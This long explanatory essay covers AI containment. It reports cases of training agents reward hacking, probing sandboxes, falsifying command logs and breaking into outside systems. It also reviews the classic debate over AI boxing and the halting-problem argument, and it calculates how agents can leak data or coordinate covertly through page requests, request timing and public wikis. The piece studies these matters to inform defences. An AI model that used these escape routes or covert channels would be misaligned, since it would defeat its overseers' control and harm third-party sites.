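The Darwin Gödel Machine did not change the model's weights. The main evidence about training that does change them comes from OpenAI's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved, including their chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes as it works), and found that the models had increasingly learned to probe and exploit their environment, particularly when the expected tools or internet access were missing or faulty.

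In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it could send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. It found a flaw that let it write files where the hidden copy was stored, used this to read the original, and earned a reward by submitting an exact copy. In another case, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make it show a particular update time, but the site had no function for setting the time. By exploring its surroundings, the agent found that its browser had administrator rights. It earned a reward by using them to take control of the machine and change the time.

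According to OpenAI, cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and probing of out-of-bounds infrastructure increased over one of those runs. OpenAI charts the rate of probing for part of that run but gives no figure in the text for either increase. The vast majority of the cheating was milder than these two examples and usually involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. In one run, unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common overall, but more serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

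OpenAI says that in the case of the copied library, the reward caused training to reinforce the behaviour. It is less definite about probing in general, saying that such rewards "can reinforce" more of it. It also says that training reinforced the use of improvised channels between agents, which "likely" made it more obvious to use the package mirror as a message board later.

Amplification predicts a rising rate of probing, but a model that is becoming more capable would also find more gaps, even if nothing rewarded it for looking. One way to separate these explanations would be to train a comparable model without the rewards for probing. OpenAI instead reviewed past training.

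METR, an organisation that tests AI models, sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) did not cover the earlier incidents in training or check the claims in OpenAI's report, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the training findings. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced this sort of misbehaviour.

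The evidence about impossible tasks is stronger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test with 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as any other. METR likewise found that the agents that began looking for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task. OpenAI found that agents also joined the message board more often when they had a larger budget for reasoning. Hard tasks tend to use more of that budget, so it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

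OpenAI says that the agents were trying to find the solutions online. METR disagrees. It found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a personal account, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, that most of the attacking agents wanted information about the scorer so that they could fool it. In either case, reward hacking led the agents to break into another company's systems.

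METR found that some agents volunteered for experiments that risked failing their own tasks in order to gather information for the others. Amplification should make this behaviour rarer, because an agent that fails its task earns no reward, just as Askenazi's suicidal programs lost their suicide code. OpenAI believes the improvised communication arose because it had trained models to work together using an official tool, and the cooperation then carried over to other channels. The same explanation may apply to the volunteering. A designer who looks only at which behaviours earned a reward would miss such side effects.

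### Can selection or training remove the behaviour?

Selection also works against behaviour that hinders reproduction, which is how Tierra's programs lost their sensing code. If exploiting a gap makes a program reproduce 10 per cent more slowly, the ratio of programs that exploit it to those that don't falls by a tenth each generation and halves in about seven. But mutation keeps reintroducing the exploit. If one copy in a million acquires it each generation, its share of the population settles at about 10⁻⁶ / 0.1, or one in 100,000. In a population of a million, that is ten programs. They would barely affect the population's average, but one may be enough for an escape.

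Training can penalize cheating when the task itself does not. Suppose that an honest attempt at an impossible task earns a reward of 0, an undetected cheat earns 1, and a detected one receives a penalty of c. If the grader detects a fraction d of cheats, the average reward for cheating is (1 − d) − dc, which is negative only if d is greater than 1 / (1 + c). The grader must therefore detect more than half of all cheats if the penalty is 1, but only more than a tenth if the penalty is 9.

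Large penalties look attractive on this arithmetic, but they also punish honest work that the grader misjudges. OpenAI points out that developers sometimes want a model to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to define which ones count as cheating. The value of d also varies, and if some cheats are harder to detect than others, training favours those.

Charles Ofria, whose story is in Lehman and colleagues' collection, ran into this problem when he tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. After every mutation, his system measured how fast the mutant reproduced in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Reproduction rates held steady for a while, then rose. Ofria had used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs.

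He changed the test inputs to match those of the normal environment, but the rates still rose. The organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their reproduction, so a fast one could pass the test by luck. He finally succeeded by tracking reproduction rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

Researchers also eventually closed GenProg's loopholes and got properly repaired programs. They could safely find the loopholes one at a time because a false perfect score does little harm. When a sandbox is connected to the internet, even the first loophole found may affect somebody outside.

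Hiding the test may reduce cheating. Zhang and colleagues hid the code that checked for imaginary tool use from the agents, because they cheated more often when they could see it, but the agent with the perfect score still cheated.

OpenAI plans to reward good conduct and discourage misbehaviour more widely in reinforcement learning, and to set thresholds at which it will intervene in a training run. Its most striking result, though, came from a change that left the models' weights alone. In preliminary experiments, it gave models the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product, and their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell by up to a factor of 100. Even after a drop that large, attacks could still occur over many runs. If models had previously attacked such infrastructure in one run in 100, 30,000 runs would have produced about 300 attacks,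 and a hundredfold drop would still leave about three.

Penalties and monitoring both need an accurate record of what the agent did. Zhang and colleagues caught their cheating agent because the archive recorded every change to its code. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to falsify tool-use records affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR, however, found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had appeared to run one command while really running another. These cases were all small in scale, and the two organisations may be describing different logs. Cotra warns that more extensive falsification might have been harder to detect.

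## What are the classic arguments for and against keeping an AI in a box?

Boxing means keeping an AI safe, whatever its aims, by restricting its contact with the world. LessWrong, a web forum where much of the debate took place, divides the problem into whether people can stop the AI from acting on the world directly and whether they can stop it from persuading them to let it out. The classic texts mostly focus on persuasion because they are about superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Not all of their arguments apply to weaker systems.

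### Early proposals and Vinge's reply

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) quotes his proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". If the machine is not docile, we have little reason to trust its advice on how to confine it.

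K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularised nanotechnology, proposed a physical box in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He worried about assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. Researchers would study them in a tiny sealed laboratory that destroyed its contents if anybody opened it, so that only information could get out. Drexler thought people could also confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely.

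The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge disagreed in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked readers to imagine being locked at home, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner, given years of their own time, could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, the prisoner would have 19 years to plan the next message while a master spent ten minutes reading the last one.

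Drexler's laboratory suits assemblers because a description of an assembler does nothing until somebody builds one. An AI's advice also does nothing until somebody acts on it, but the AI can tailor its advice to what people are likely to do. Vinge's argument also has a gap, because thinking faster gives the prisoner more time but no new evidence about the masters, who can ignore advice they cannot check. The argument works best against masters who keep acting on such advice for a long time.

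### The AI-box experiments

Many people argued that a guard could simply refuse to let the AI out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, believed that a superhuman mind could talk its way past any guard, and in 2002 he offered to test this by playing the AI himself. The other player, the gatekeeper, would talk to him by text for at least two hours and decide whether to let him out. Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper for keeping him in the box until the end.

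He played Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out. He then wrote rules for future games. The gatekeeper may resist in any way, even by dropping out of character, but must keep talking. The AI player may not offer or threaten anything in real life, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI does not count. If the gatekeeper wants to test the AI's cure for cancer or read its source code, the AI player decides what the gatekeeper finds. There is only one gatekeeper, who may not consult friends. Afterwards the players reveal only the outcome, unless both agree to say more.

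One rule of Yudkowsky's AI-box game concerns internet access. The AI player does not win if the gatekeeper keeps the AI in the box but gives it "input-only access" to the internet, over a connection that can send any request for a page. Yudkowsky lists such access among the things a real AI could obviously use to escape, but the game tests only whether the gatekeeper will knowingly release the AI.

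People then began offering Yudkowsky stakes of thousands of dollars, and he played three more games. He beat Carl Shulman, lost to Russell Wallace and to a player known as D. Alex, and stopped. Justin Corwin played the AI in another 26 games. According to LessWrong, Corwin's games had no time limit, and he approached his gatekeepers, whereas Yudkowsky's had approached him. Both men won many games but not all, according to the same source, which doesn't include a count of Corwin's wins. A later player, Tuxedage, found several faults in Yudkowsky's rules and wrote his own changes to them in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*.

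A single honest win is enough to refute the claim that nobody could ever be talked into opening the box, but it is very weak evidence of how often this would happen. Yudkowsky won three games out of five. Even if those games were a random sample, a 95 per cent confidence interval for his success rate would run from about 15 to 95 per cent. The opponents were far from a random sample. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and could not imagine being persuaded, and he relaxed it for the later games because the money tempted him. Corwin chose his own opponents. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

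The secrecy makes them weaker still. Yudkowsky withheld the transcripts so that sceptics couldn't read one and decide that they would never have been persuaded. But without transcripts, nobody can tell whether a gatekeeper was persuaded or had some other motive, such as wanting to publicise the danger. His two losses count against outright collusion, since he is unlikely to have arranged to lose money in public.

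The games also differ from a real box. A superintelligence might do better than the human who played the AI, but the early gatekeepers had little to lose by giving in. Shulman, who said he had tried to be indifferent to the money, thought that Yudkowsky could not beat anyone with a meaningful reason outside the game to win. Yudkowsky's losses fit this view, but there were only two. A real gatekeeper would have far more at stake, though a real AI could also offer far more for its release.

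A real project could also change the rules. It could require several people to agree, have someone the AI doesn't know about review the conversation, or make sure nobody who talks to the AI has the power to release it. Yudkowsky suggested games with a committee of gatekeepers but did not have time to run them. Shulman still favoured boxing after losing his game.

### Leakproof worlds and oracles

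In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered creating AI in a stricter box, a simulated world that lets nothing in or out. He called this a "leakproof" singularity, and concluded that a perfect version is impossible or at least pointless. People can't observe the AI unless information comes out, and that information may affect what they do. He also worried about information leaking in, because an AI that learned about human psychology could use that knowledge to manipulate its observers. He still saw value in a simulated world as a first stage, where people could study an AI before deciding whether to let it into the real world.

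The harm that can come from observing a system depends on the system. Ray inspected Tierra's programs for years and published their code with little risk of manipulation, because the programs had no information about him and no means of modelling a reader. A language model trained on human writing starts with information about people and a means of modelling them.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined oracles, boxed AIs that act on the world only by answering questions. They thought an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous, because its answers affect what people do. One precaution they discussed was resetting the oracle after each question so that it could not pursue a plan over many conversations or slowly build up a picture of the questioner. This resembles Lampson's rule that a confined program should be memoryless,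 and it is just as hard to apply to a system in training.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, built on Lampson more directly in *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012). He defined the AI confinement problem as keeping an AI where it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless its keepers authorise it. He proposed limiting the legitimate channel to "safe" questions and simple replies, such as yes or no, to reduce what the AI could do with it. A safe question is one that people could answer without the AI, given enough time, so they gain speed without relying on answers they could not work out themselves.

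A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so an AI that answers one such question a day can send at most 365 bits a year through its answers, enough to spell out about 75 letters. It might send more by varying how long it takes to reply, but its keepers can prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time. Even so, thousands of people may die if engineers ask whether a dam will survive a flood and act on a false "yes". Limiting the AI to yes-or-no answers therefore protects people only if somebody checks the answers or if a wrong one would do little damage.

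Even with these precautions, Yampolskiy did not want an AI released for behaving well in the box. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) quotes his view that an AI should "never be let out" of the box "regardless of circumstances". This policy removes the decision Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had to make. It also rules out Chalmers's plan to study a confined AI before deciding whether to release it, so the AI would be useful only for its answers.

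### Useful answers have to leave the box

These texts share a dilemma. Blocking all output from the box would make the AI useless, but any output can influence the people who receive it, and a capable AI might choose its output to influence them.

The dilemma arises even if the AI has no goal of escaping. Suppose people breed programs in a sandbox and choose which to copy by reading each program's report. Programs whose reports impress these people will spread, whether or not the reports are true. Selection would then favour influence over the observers, even if no program had any representation of them.

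A boxed AI has to send out some output to be useful, but the amount of influence that output gives it varies greatly. A message of n bits can take 2ⁿ different forms, so 20 bits allow about a million messages, and a page of prose allows vastly more. How people use a message matters as much as its length. If they can check it before relying on it, the AI has less scope to mislead them.

Formal proofs are the best test of this. Every step in a formal proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a fairly small program can check the proof, and nobody has to understand it or trust its author. Suppose a bank asks a boxed AI to prove that its software never displays one customer's balance to another. If a sound checker accepts the proof, the theorem follows from its assumptions, even if the AI is dishonest.

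The AI could still influence the bank by hiding a message in its choice of proof, since most theorems have a huge number of valid ones. To prevent this, the bank can have the checker report only whether the proof is valid and then delete the text. The AI can then only supply a proof or withhold one, and because it might withhold one deliberately, the bank should conclude little from a failure. A malformed proof might also exploit a flaw in the checker, so the checker needs its own sandbox. Finally, the bank may have asked for the wrong theorem. Software that never displays another customer's balance might still reveal it through its response time, a covert channel the theorem does not cover.

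Paul Christiano, who later led work on language-model alignment at OpenAI, wrote two LessWrong posts in December 2010 about boxing an AI and handling its output. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* proposes using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. The AI and its results would both be encrypted, so people watching the computer could not read what the AI produced or be persuaded by it. A checking program, running under the same encryption, would decide whether a result was safe to decrypt.

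An AI would find it hard to talk its way out of such a box, because it would have nobody to talk to. But computing on encrypted data was then enormously slower than ordinary computing, and somebody would have to write the checking program. Christiano had in mind one that could certify a new AI as friendly, which he accepted was probably incredibly difficult to make. He still thought the encryption was worth having as a quarantine, because it would let people put off deciding what to do with a dangerous program.

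*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* asks what work people could safely get from an AI they did not trust at all. It concentrates on questions whose answers people can verify, such as whether a statement has a proof. This approach largely resolves the dilemma for those questions, but the results of many valuable tasks can't be checked this way. For example, a research agent's answer about rainfall in Kenya depends on which records it chose and how it handled the gaps in them, and a proof checker can't verify whether it chose well.

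A browser-like connection also breaks an assumption in nearly all these texts, that a person or a program checks what passes through the AI's only channel to the outside. When an agent requests a web page, it sends output to a stranger's server, usually before any human has read it. OpenAI's agents reached the open internet in 2026 without having to persuade anyone.

### The halting-problem argument

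Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle, which is the most sweeping claim in this debate. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case.

He started by supposing that a perfect tester existed. Somebody could then write a program that runs the tester on the program's own code. The program would run for ever if the tester predicted that it would stop, and stop if the tester predicted that it would run for ever. The tester would be wrong either way, so a perfect tester cannot exist.

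Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harmful programs would also solve the halting problem. Call the test Harm(R, D). It takes any program R and any input D, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running R on D will harm humans. Now choose any program T and any input I, and suppose you want to know whether T halts on I. Build a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), which does two things in order:

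1. It runs T on I, in isolation, so that this step cannot hurt anybody.
2. If that finishes, it carries out an action known to harm humans.

HaltHarm harms humans if T halts on I. If T never halts, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful action. So

Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) = TRUE if and only if T halts on I.

You could therefore find out whether T halts on I by applying the harm test to HaltHarm, without running it. Turing proved that no method can do this for every T and I, so no perfect harm test can exist.

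Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. Such a strategy requires the harm test. They also assume that a superintelligence can run any program that a general-purpose computer can, that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that it has at least one harmful action available.

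The proof is sound but covers less than the title suggests. It shows that no single method gives the right answer for every program, but people can still establish that some particular programs are harmless. This is easy for a program that adds two numbers and stops, and possible with enough work for some harder cases. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, tiny abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before halting. No general method can identify them, and in 2021 nobody knew whether about 40 machines with only five internal states would ever halt. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every five-state case with a computer-checked proof. The example also shows how hard prediction can be, since that proof didn't cover six-state machines and any AI system is vastly more complicated.

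A safety test doesn't have to be perfect, either. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can use approximate tests, and say that the error rate can at best be made arbitrarily small, but not zero. The two possible errors, letting a harmful program through and blocking a harmless one, have different consequences. A test that blocks every program it cannot clear may never let a harmful one through, but it will block many harmless ones. The extreme version, which is easy to compute, blocks every program. The theorem shows that no general test can let through everything harmless and nothing harmful, so the dilemma about usefulness returns.

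A program is also easier to check if its running time and input are fixed in advance. No method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever try to contact a forbidden address. But you can find out whether a program will do so in its first billion steps on a fixed input by running a copy in isolation for that many steps. If the sandbox stops the real program at the same point, you don't need to know what it would have done later. This fails when the input comes from the live web, because the pages may differ from those in the trial. A proxy avoids the need to predict by checking each request when the program makes it, but it can't detect whether a request to a permitted address will do harm.

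The proof even depends on a working sandbox. Its first step is harmless only because T runs in isolation, and its second assumes that the program can carry out a harmful action, which a sandbox is supposed to prevent. Alfonseca and colleagues prove that it is undecidable whether a program that can act on the world will do harm. Whether a sandbox will contain the program is a separate question, which engineers can study without being able to predict what the program will do.

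Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate some of this, noting that engineers already use formal verification (proving that a program has certain properties) in safety-critical work such as train scheduling. They argue that it covers only highly restricted programs and inputs, and that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not operate under such restrictions. They may be right, but this is a judgement about what makes an AI useful and does not follow from the theorem. They also point out that people run billions of ordinary programs every day without any proof of absolute safety. The theorem applies to the software on a phone too, so it cannot by itself show that an AI is more dangerous than a phone.

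### Boxing as a partial measure

Few of these authors thought a box would hold a superintelligence for ever, but some favoured using one anyway. LessWrong considers it unlikely that anyone could box an AGI in the long term, but allows that trying may add some safety. Shulman thought boxing would work better on modestly superintelligent systems and took few enough resources to be worth using on a wider range of systems.

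One benefit is delay. A box that holds for six months gives people six months to study the system, improve the box or decide to switch the system off. The value of the delay depends on whether they use it for any of these.

A box can also help people detect escape attempts. Bostrom's list of control methods includes tripwires, which shut an AI down automatically if it shows signs of becoming dangerous. If each escape attempt has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding unnoticed and one chance in ten of setting off an alarm, the alarm will come first about 99 times in 100. A weak box with a good alarm can therefore be useful, as long as somebody stops the system when the alarm sounds. If the system gets better at hiding its attempts and the chance of an alarm falls to one in 1,000, an unnoticed escape is as likely to come first as an alarm. Removing only the variants that people catch can push an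 evolving or learning system toward hiding its attempts, just as penalties for cheating can.

Boxing also makes tests less dangerous. Babcock and colleagues point out that safety tests may themselves be unsafe, which is a reason to put some barrier around the first ones. But good behaviour in a box is weak evidence of what an AI would do outside, and less informative than bad behaviour, because an AI that can tell it is in a box may behave well for as long as it is there.

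The case for boxing is strongest for systems that are not superhuman. Vinge's prisoner is dangerous because of an enormous advantage in speed, and Yudkowsky's claim was about a mind that thinks both faster and better than a human. Without those advantages, an ordinary lock, a second reviewer or a limit on running time may be enough to contain a system. But weaker systems can still find an error in the box, as OpenAI's agents did, and a skilled hacking agent doesn't need to be better than people at everything to escape.

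One objection that remains even if the box works is that it may make its owners overconfident, leading them to build or train a system they would otherwise have left alone. This is a real drawback, though hard to measure, and it applies to any safety measure that people trust too much.

The other objection is that a box contains only one AI. Vinge argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman mind safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous versions. The same pressure applies to boxes. A company whose AI may answer only yes or no will lose customers to one whose AI can browse the web and run code, and the company can open the box at any time without the AI tricking it. Advocates can reply that a competitor's recklessness doesn't justify one's own, and that what a careful developer learns from a boxed system may help others. But the careful developer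 faces the same competition, and each new permission that makes its AI more useful also gives the AI another way to affect the outside world.

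## What can pass in and out through a browser-like interface?

An AI agent's "browser" may be anything from a search box over saved pages to a full copy of Chrome with someone's saved passwords. These interfaces differ in what the agent gains, what it can affect outside the sandbox and how much of its activity the operator can inspect. An agent that needs rainfall figures for Kenya could use any of them.

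### From a stored copy to a shell

The narrowest interface is a stored copy of the web. The operator downloads a collection of pages in advance, scans them if needed, and puts them inside the sandbox. The agent can search and read the pages without sending anything out, so it can't affect any website. The copy also stays the same from run to run, so a developer can compare successive generations of an evolving population without changes in the web affecting the results. But the agent can't find information published after the download, such as more recent rainfall figures.

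With a cached search tool, the agent types a query and receives pages from a store that the operator maintains. If a page is missing, the tool fetches it from the live web and keeps a copy. The agent gets fresher information, but the company that runs the search engine may see the agent's queries, and a website receives a request the first time any agent requests one of its pages. The operator can record each query and the exact text that came back.

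OpenAI's WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only browser, was only slightly less restricted. It could send a query to Microsoft's Bing search engine, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on a page and save a quotation (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), but it could not fill in a form. A person could read the log of a whole session as a short list of commands.

If the agent can fetch pages from an allowlist, it can download the original tables directly from the Kenyan weather service. In principle it can affect only the sites on the list. The operator's proxy can identify the site each request goes to, but most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt it to read the full address and the page. A permitted site may also fetch pages from other sites. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, reports in *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities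 found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) that agents it believes OpenAI operated made a few edits to the settings of a citation tool. It thinks they were trying to use the tool as a proxy to get data from elsewhere. An operator who had put Wikipedia on an allowlist would probably not have meant to allow that.

An agent that can fetch any page can read the whole public web and send requests to any server on it, including one that somebody set up to receive them. The operator can still log every address but can no longer review the destinations in advance.

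Many databases provide figures only after a visitor fills in a form, for instance to choose weather stations and years. An agent that can fill in forms can use these databases, but it can also post comments, open accounts and order goods. The operator can inspect the text the agent submits, but also has to know what each website will do with it.

A full browser logged in to somebody's accounts lets the agent act as that person, so the agent can read a subscription archive and perhaps also the person's email. The operator can record the screen and every click, but a click on "send" looks much the same whether or not the message is harmless. Modern pages also run scripts that make their own requests, so the log fills up with traffic the agent did not choose.

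The widest interface is a shell, or command line, with network access. The agent can write a program that sends thousands of requests a minute, uses protocols no browser supports and encrypts data before sending it. The operator can see the commands, the destinations and the volume of traffic, but may not be able to read the contents. A program could also copy itself to another computer more easily from a shell than from any other interface.

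Real products mix these interfaces. In *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found by experiment that ChatGPT could run code in a container with no general outbound internet access. The code could install packages through proxies that OpenAI curates, and a separate tool could download files from selected public addresses. This shell was narrower than a browser that can open any page. The package proxies still needed protecting, because OpenAI's research agents had reached the internet through a package server of this general kind.

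### Why read-only access can still write

The web's basic protocol distinguishes requests that get a page from requests that submit data. By convention, getting a page should not change anything important, so an operator may try to make an agent's access read-only by blocking submissions. This works only if every website the agent can reach follows the convention.

An agent can change something on some websites just by requesting a page. In 2005 Google released Web Accelerator, a program that fetched the links on a page in advance so that they would open faster. Some web applications had links for deleting items, and Web Accelerator deleted people's work by fetching those links. Links that confirm an email address or cancel a subscription can work the same way.

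Reading can also do harm through volume, even when each request would be harmless alone, as with the packets in Tierra's packet storms. According to the Wikimedia Foundation, agents it attributes to OpenAI made millions of automated requests and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which searches its database of facts. This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May 2026. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems* reports that OpenAI is reviewing the activity with Wikimedia but has not independently verified that its agents contributed to the outage.

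In 2021, Nakano and colleagues warned that a research agent able to use web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its own answer, and that reinforcement learning would probably reinforce this behaviour if the model stumbled on it. They considered the risk very low for WebGPT, which could only search and follow existing links and was far from capable enough to get round that limit. Clubic's *OpenAI : des images privées d’utilisateurs envoyées par erreur* describes a similar case that OpenAI disclosed in mid-September 2026, in which some of its models had published files online without authorisation, solely to cite them as sources.

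### The German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language wiki for programmers that anybody can edit. It is 25 years old, and people had edited it about 20 times in the past decade. In the early summer of 2026, AI agents edited it about 17,000 times.

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen write in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* that they believe OpenAI agents could read the internet for their task but were not supposed to write to it, and that the agents found a way to write using their read access.

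The task was a series of questions, usually five, to research on the web, such as how common tobacco use was in the United States in 1990. In one example, an agent had nearly 16 minutes for the first question. It then had 43 and a half minutes of "downtime", when it could search but did not know the next question. When that question arrived, it had 65 seconds to answer. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so an agent that learned its next question from the wiki at the start of the downtime had about 40 times as long to work on it.

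Agents first tried to edit a different wiki on 11 May. On 24 May they began posting lists of useful links on DseWiki, and on 16 June they started messaging each other in large numbers, making about 13,000 edits over the next seven days. They used the wiki as a shared memory that OpenAI did not control, trading answers and ways around their restrictions and storing compressed pieces of an American education dataset across several pages. When the site's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent made a backup whose name started with ZZZ.

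The researchers had several kinds of evidence about who ran the agents. The agents used more than 3,700 different names, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and according to Reuters about half of the agents used names that alluded to OpenAI. The names are weak evidence, because anyone can use any name. About 98.5 per cent of the edits came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. There was stronger evidence in the page requests. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received requests from the internet addresses that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT's page-fetching tool. This suggests that the agents used OpenAI's models, though an outside customer might have been running them.

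The best evidence that OpenAI itself ran the agents came from the wiki's public visitor log. On 21 June, people began viewing the pages from addresses registered to OpenAI and associated with its San Francisco headquarters. The agents stopped posting the next day, apart from edits on 1 and 2 July. The researchers also pointed out that a six-week operation on this scale would be expensive for an outsider, and that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would probably have blocked at least one of the attacks the agents tried.

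OpenAI then confirmed the incident in a statement on 5 September, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reprints in full. The company said that "our agents wrote to several internet sites" and that it had considered this an instance of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intended) similar to ones it had already shared. It also said that there was no clear standard for reporting such cases and promised a framework. The explanation is hard to fully accept, because the agents had written to somebody else's website without permission and its administrator had been deleting the pages by hand.

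Reuters had reported that OpenAI knew about the incident weeks before it became public, and that attempts to widen the internal review met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that lawyers had obstructed the investigation. Lukasz Olejnik, a security specialist at King's College London, viewed the agents' interference with the site as attempted hacking, which OpenAI also disputed.

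Other parts of the story remain unproven. The researchers could read what the agents wrote on the wiki but not their chains of thought, so they had to infer the agents' motives. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) refers to models in training, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or of a test. If it was a test and its results did not affect any later model, the agents' success would not have been reinforced. The researchers also inferred from the timing alone that OpenAI stopped the activity in June.

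No one outside the AI companies knows how many sites agents used this way, either. Fortune (2026) reported at least 12 more. It said researchers think these agents were a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face, because these had permission to use the web. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described a group of volunteers who had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds were only a few posts, and nobody had linked most of the new sites to a particular company.

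OpenAI now calls such posting "agent spam". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the company has published summaries of this and other misbehaviour without identifying the sites. This protects sites with unrepaired flaws but makes it hard for volunteers to match their findings to OpenAI's list.

### How much information a request can carry

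A wiki edit is an obvious way to send a message, but an ordinary page request can also carry one. If a sender chooses one of N possible signals, such as which page to request, the choice carries at most log₂ N bits.

Suppose an agent can fetch any address on a permitted site, and the last 100 characters of the address can be whatever it likes. If each character can be one of 64 symbols, such as letters, digits and a couple of punctuation marks, it carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Then:

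- one request carries 100 × 6 = 600 bits, or 75 bytes;
- 10,000 requests carry 750,000 bytes, or 750 kilobytes.

That is enough for the text of a long novel. The website doesn't need a page at the address, because its server receives the request before replying that nothing is there.

If the operator instead permits only 1,024 pages and the agent can't change their addresses, each visit is a choice among 1,024 options and carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. In 10,000 visits the agent can send 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes, which is about 2,000 words. This is a sixtieth of the previous figure, but the agent can send it by requesting only pages the operator has approved.

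The timing of a request can also carry information. If the agent can send it at any second within a period of about 17 minutes, it has roughly 1,024 moments to choose from, and its choice carries another 10 bits. Releasing requests on a fixed schedule prevents this, as it does for a boxed AI's answers.

These figures are upper limits. Somebody also has to see the requests and know how to decode them. The website's owner, its hosting company and any search company that handles the agent's queries can see them. Firms whose tracking scripts run on the page may see visits too, and anyone can see them if the site publishes its visitor records, as DseWiki did. The recipient may be another agent. Two copies of the same model might arrive at the same code without agreeing on it, since they have the same weights and would tend to reason alike. In an evolving population, a code could emerge without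 anyone devising it. If programs did better by responding to the traces that others left, selection could gradually turn those traces into signals.

Whether a given capacity matters depends on the size of the secret. An agent could leak a 128-bit encryption key in 13 visits to the approved pages. Sending out a terabyte of model weights, 75 bytes at a time, would take about 13 billion requests, which any operator should notice. Stopping an agent from sending out its own weights is therefore much easier than stopping it from leaking a password.

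Caching reduces how much the outside world can see. If the operator has stored all 1,024 pages beforehand, the agent's visits never reach the website. If the cache fetches each page on first use and keeps it permanently, the website sees at most one request per page. Apart from timing, the agent can then send information only through which pages it requests and in what order. There are about 2.7 × 1,024! possible sequences, where 1,024! is the number of ways to order all the pages. The base-2 logarithm of the number of sequences is about 8,770, so the agent can send about 8,770 bits, or 1.1 kilobytes, in total, however often it views the pages.

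A shared cache can create a channel between agents. If a page loads unusually quickly, another agent has probably requested it already. The operator can remove this signal by making every reply take the same amount of time or by giving each agent its own cache.

Fixed request forms limit what the agent can express. Instead of writing an address, it might pick a country, a year and a type of measurement from menus. With 200 countries, 100 years and five measurements, there are 100,000 possible requests, so each request carries less than 17 bits, compared with 600 for the free-form address. The agent could still get its rainfall figures, but it couldn't find an unexpected document that explains why some of them are wrong.

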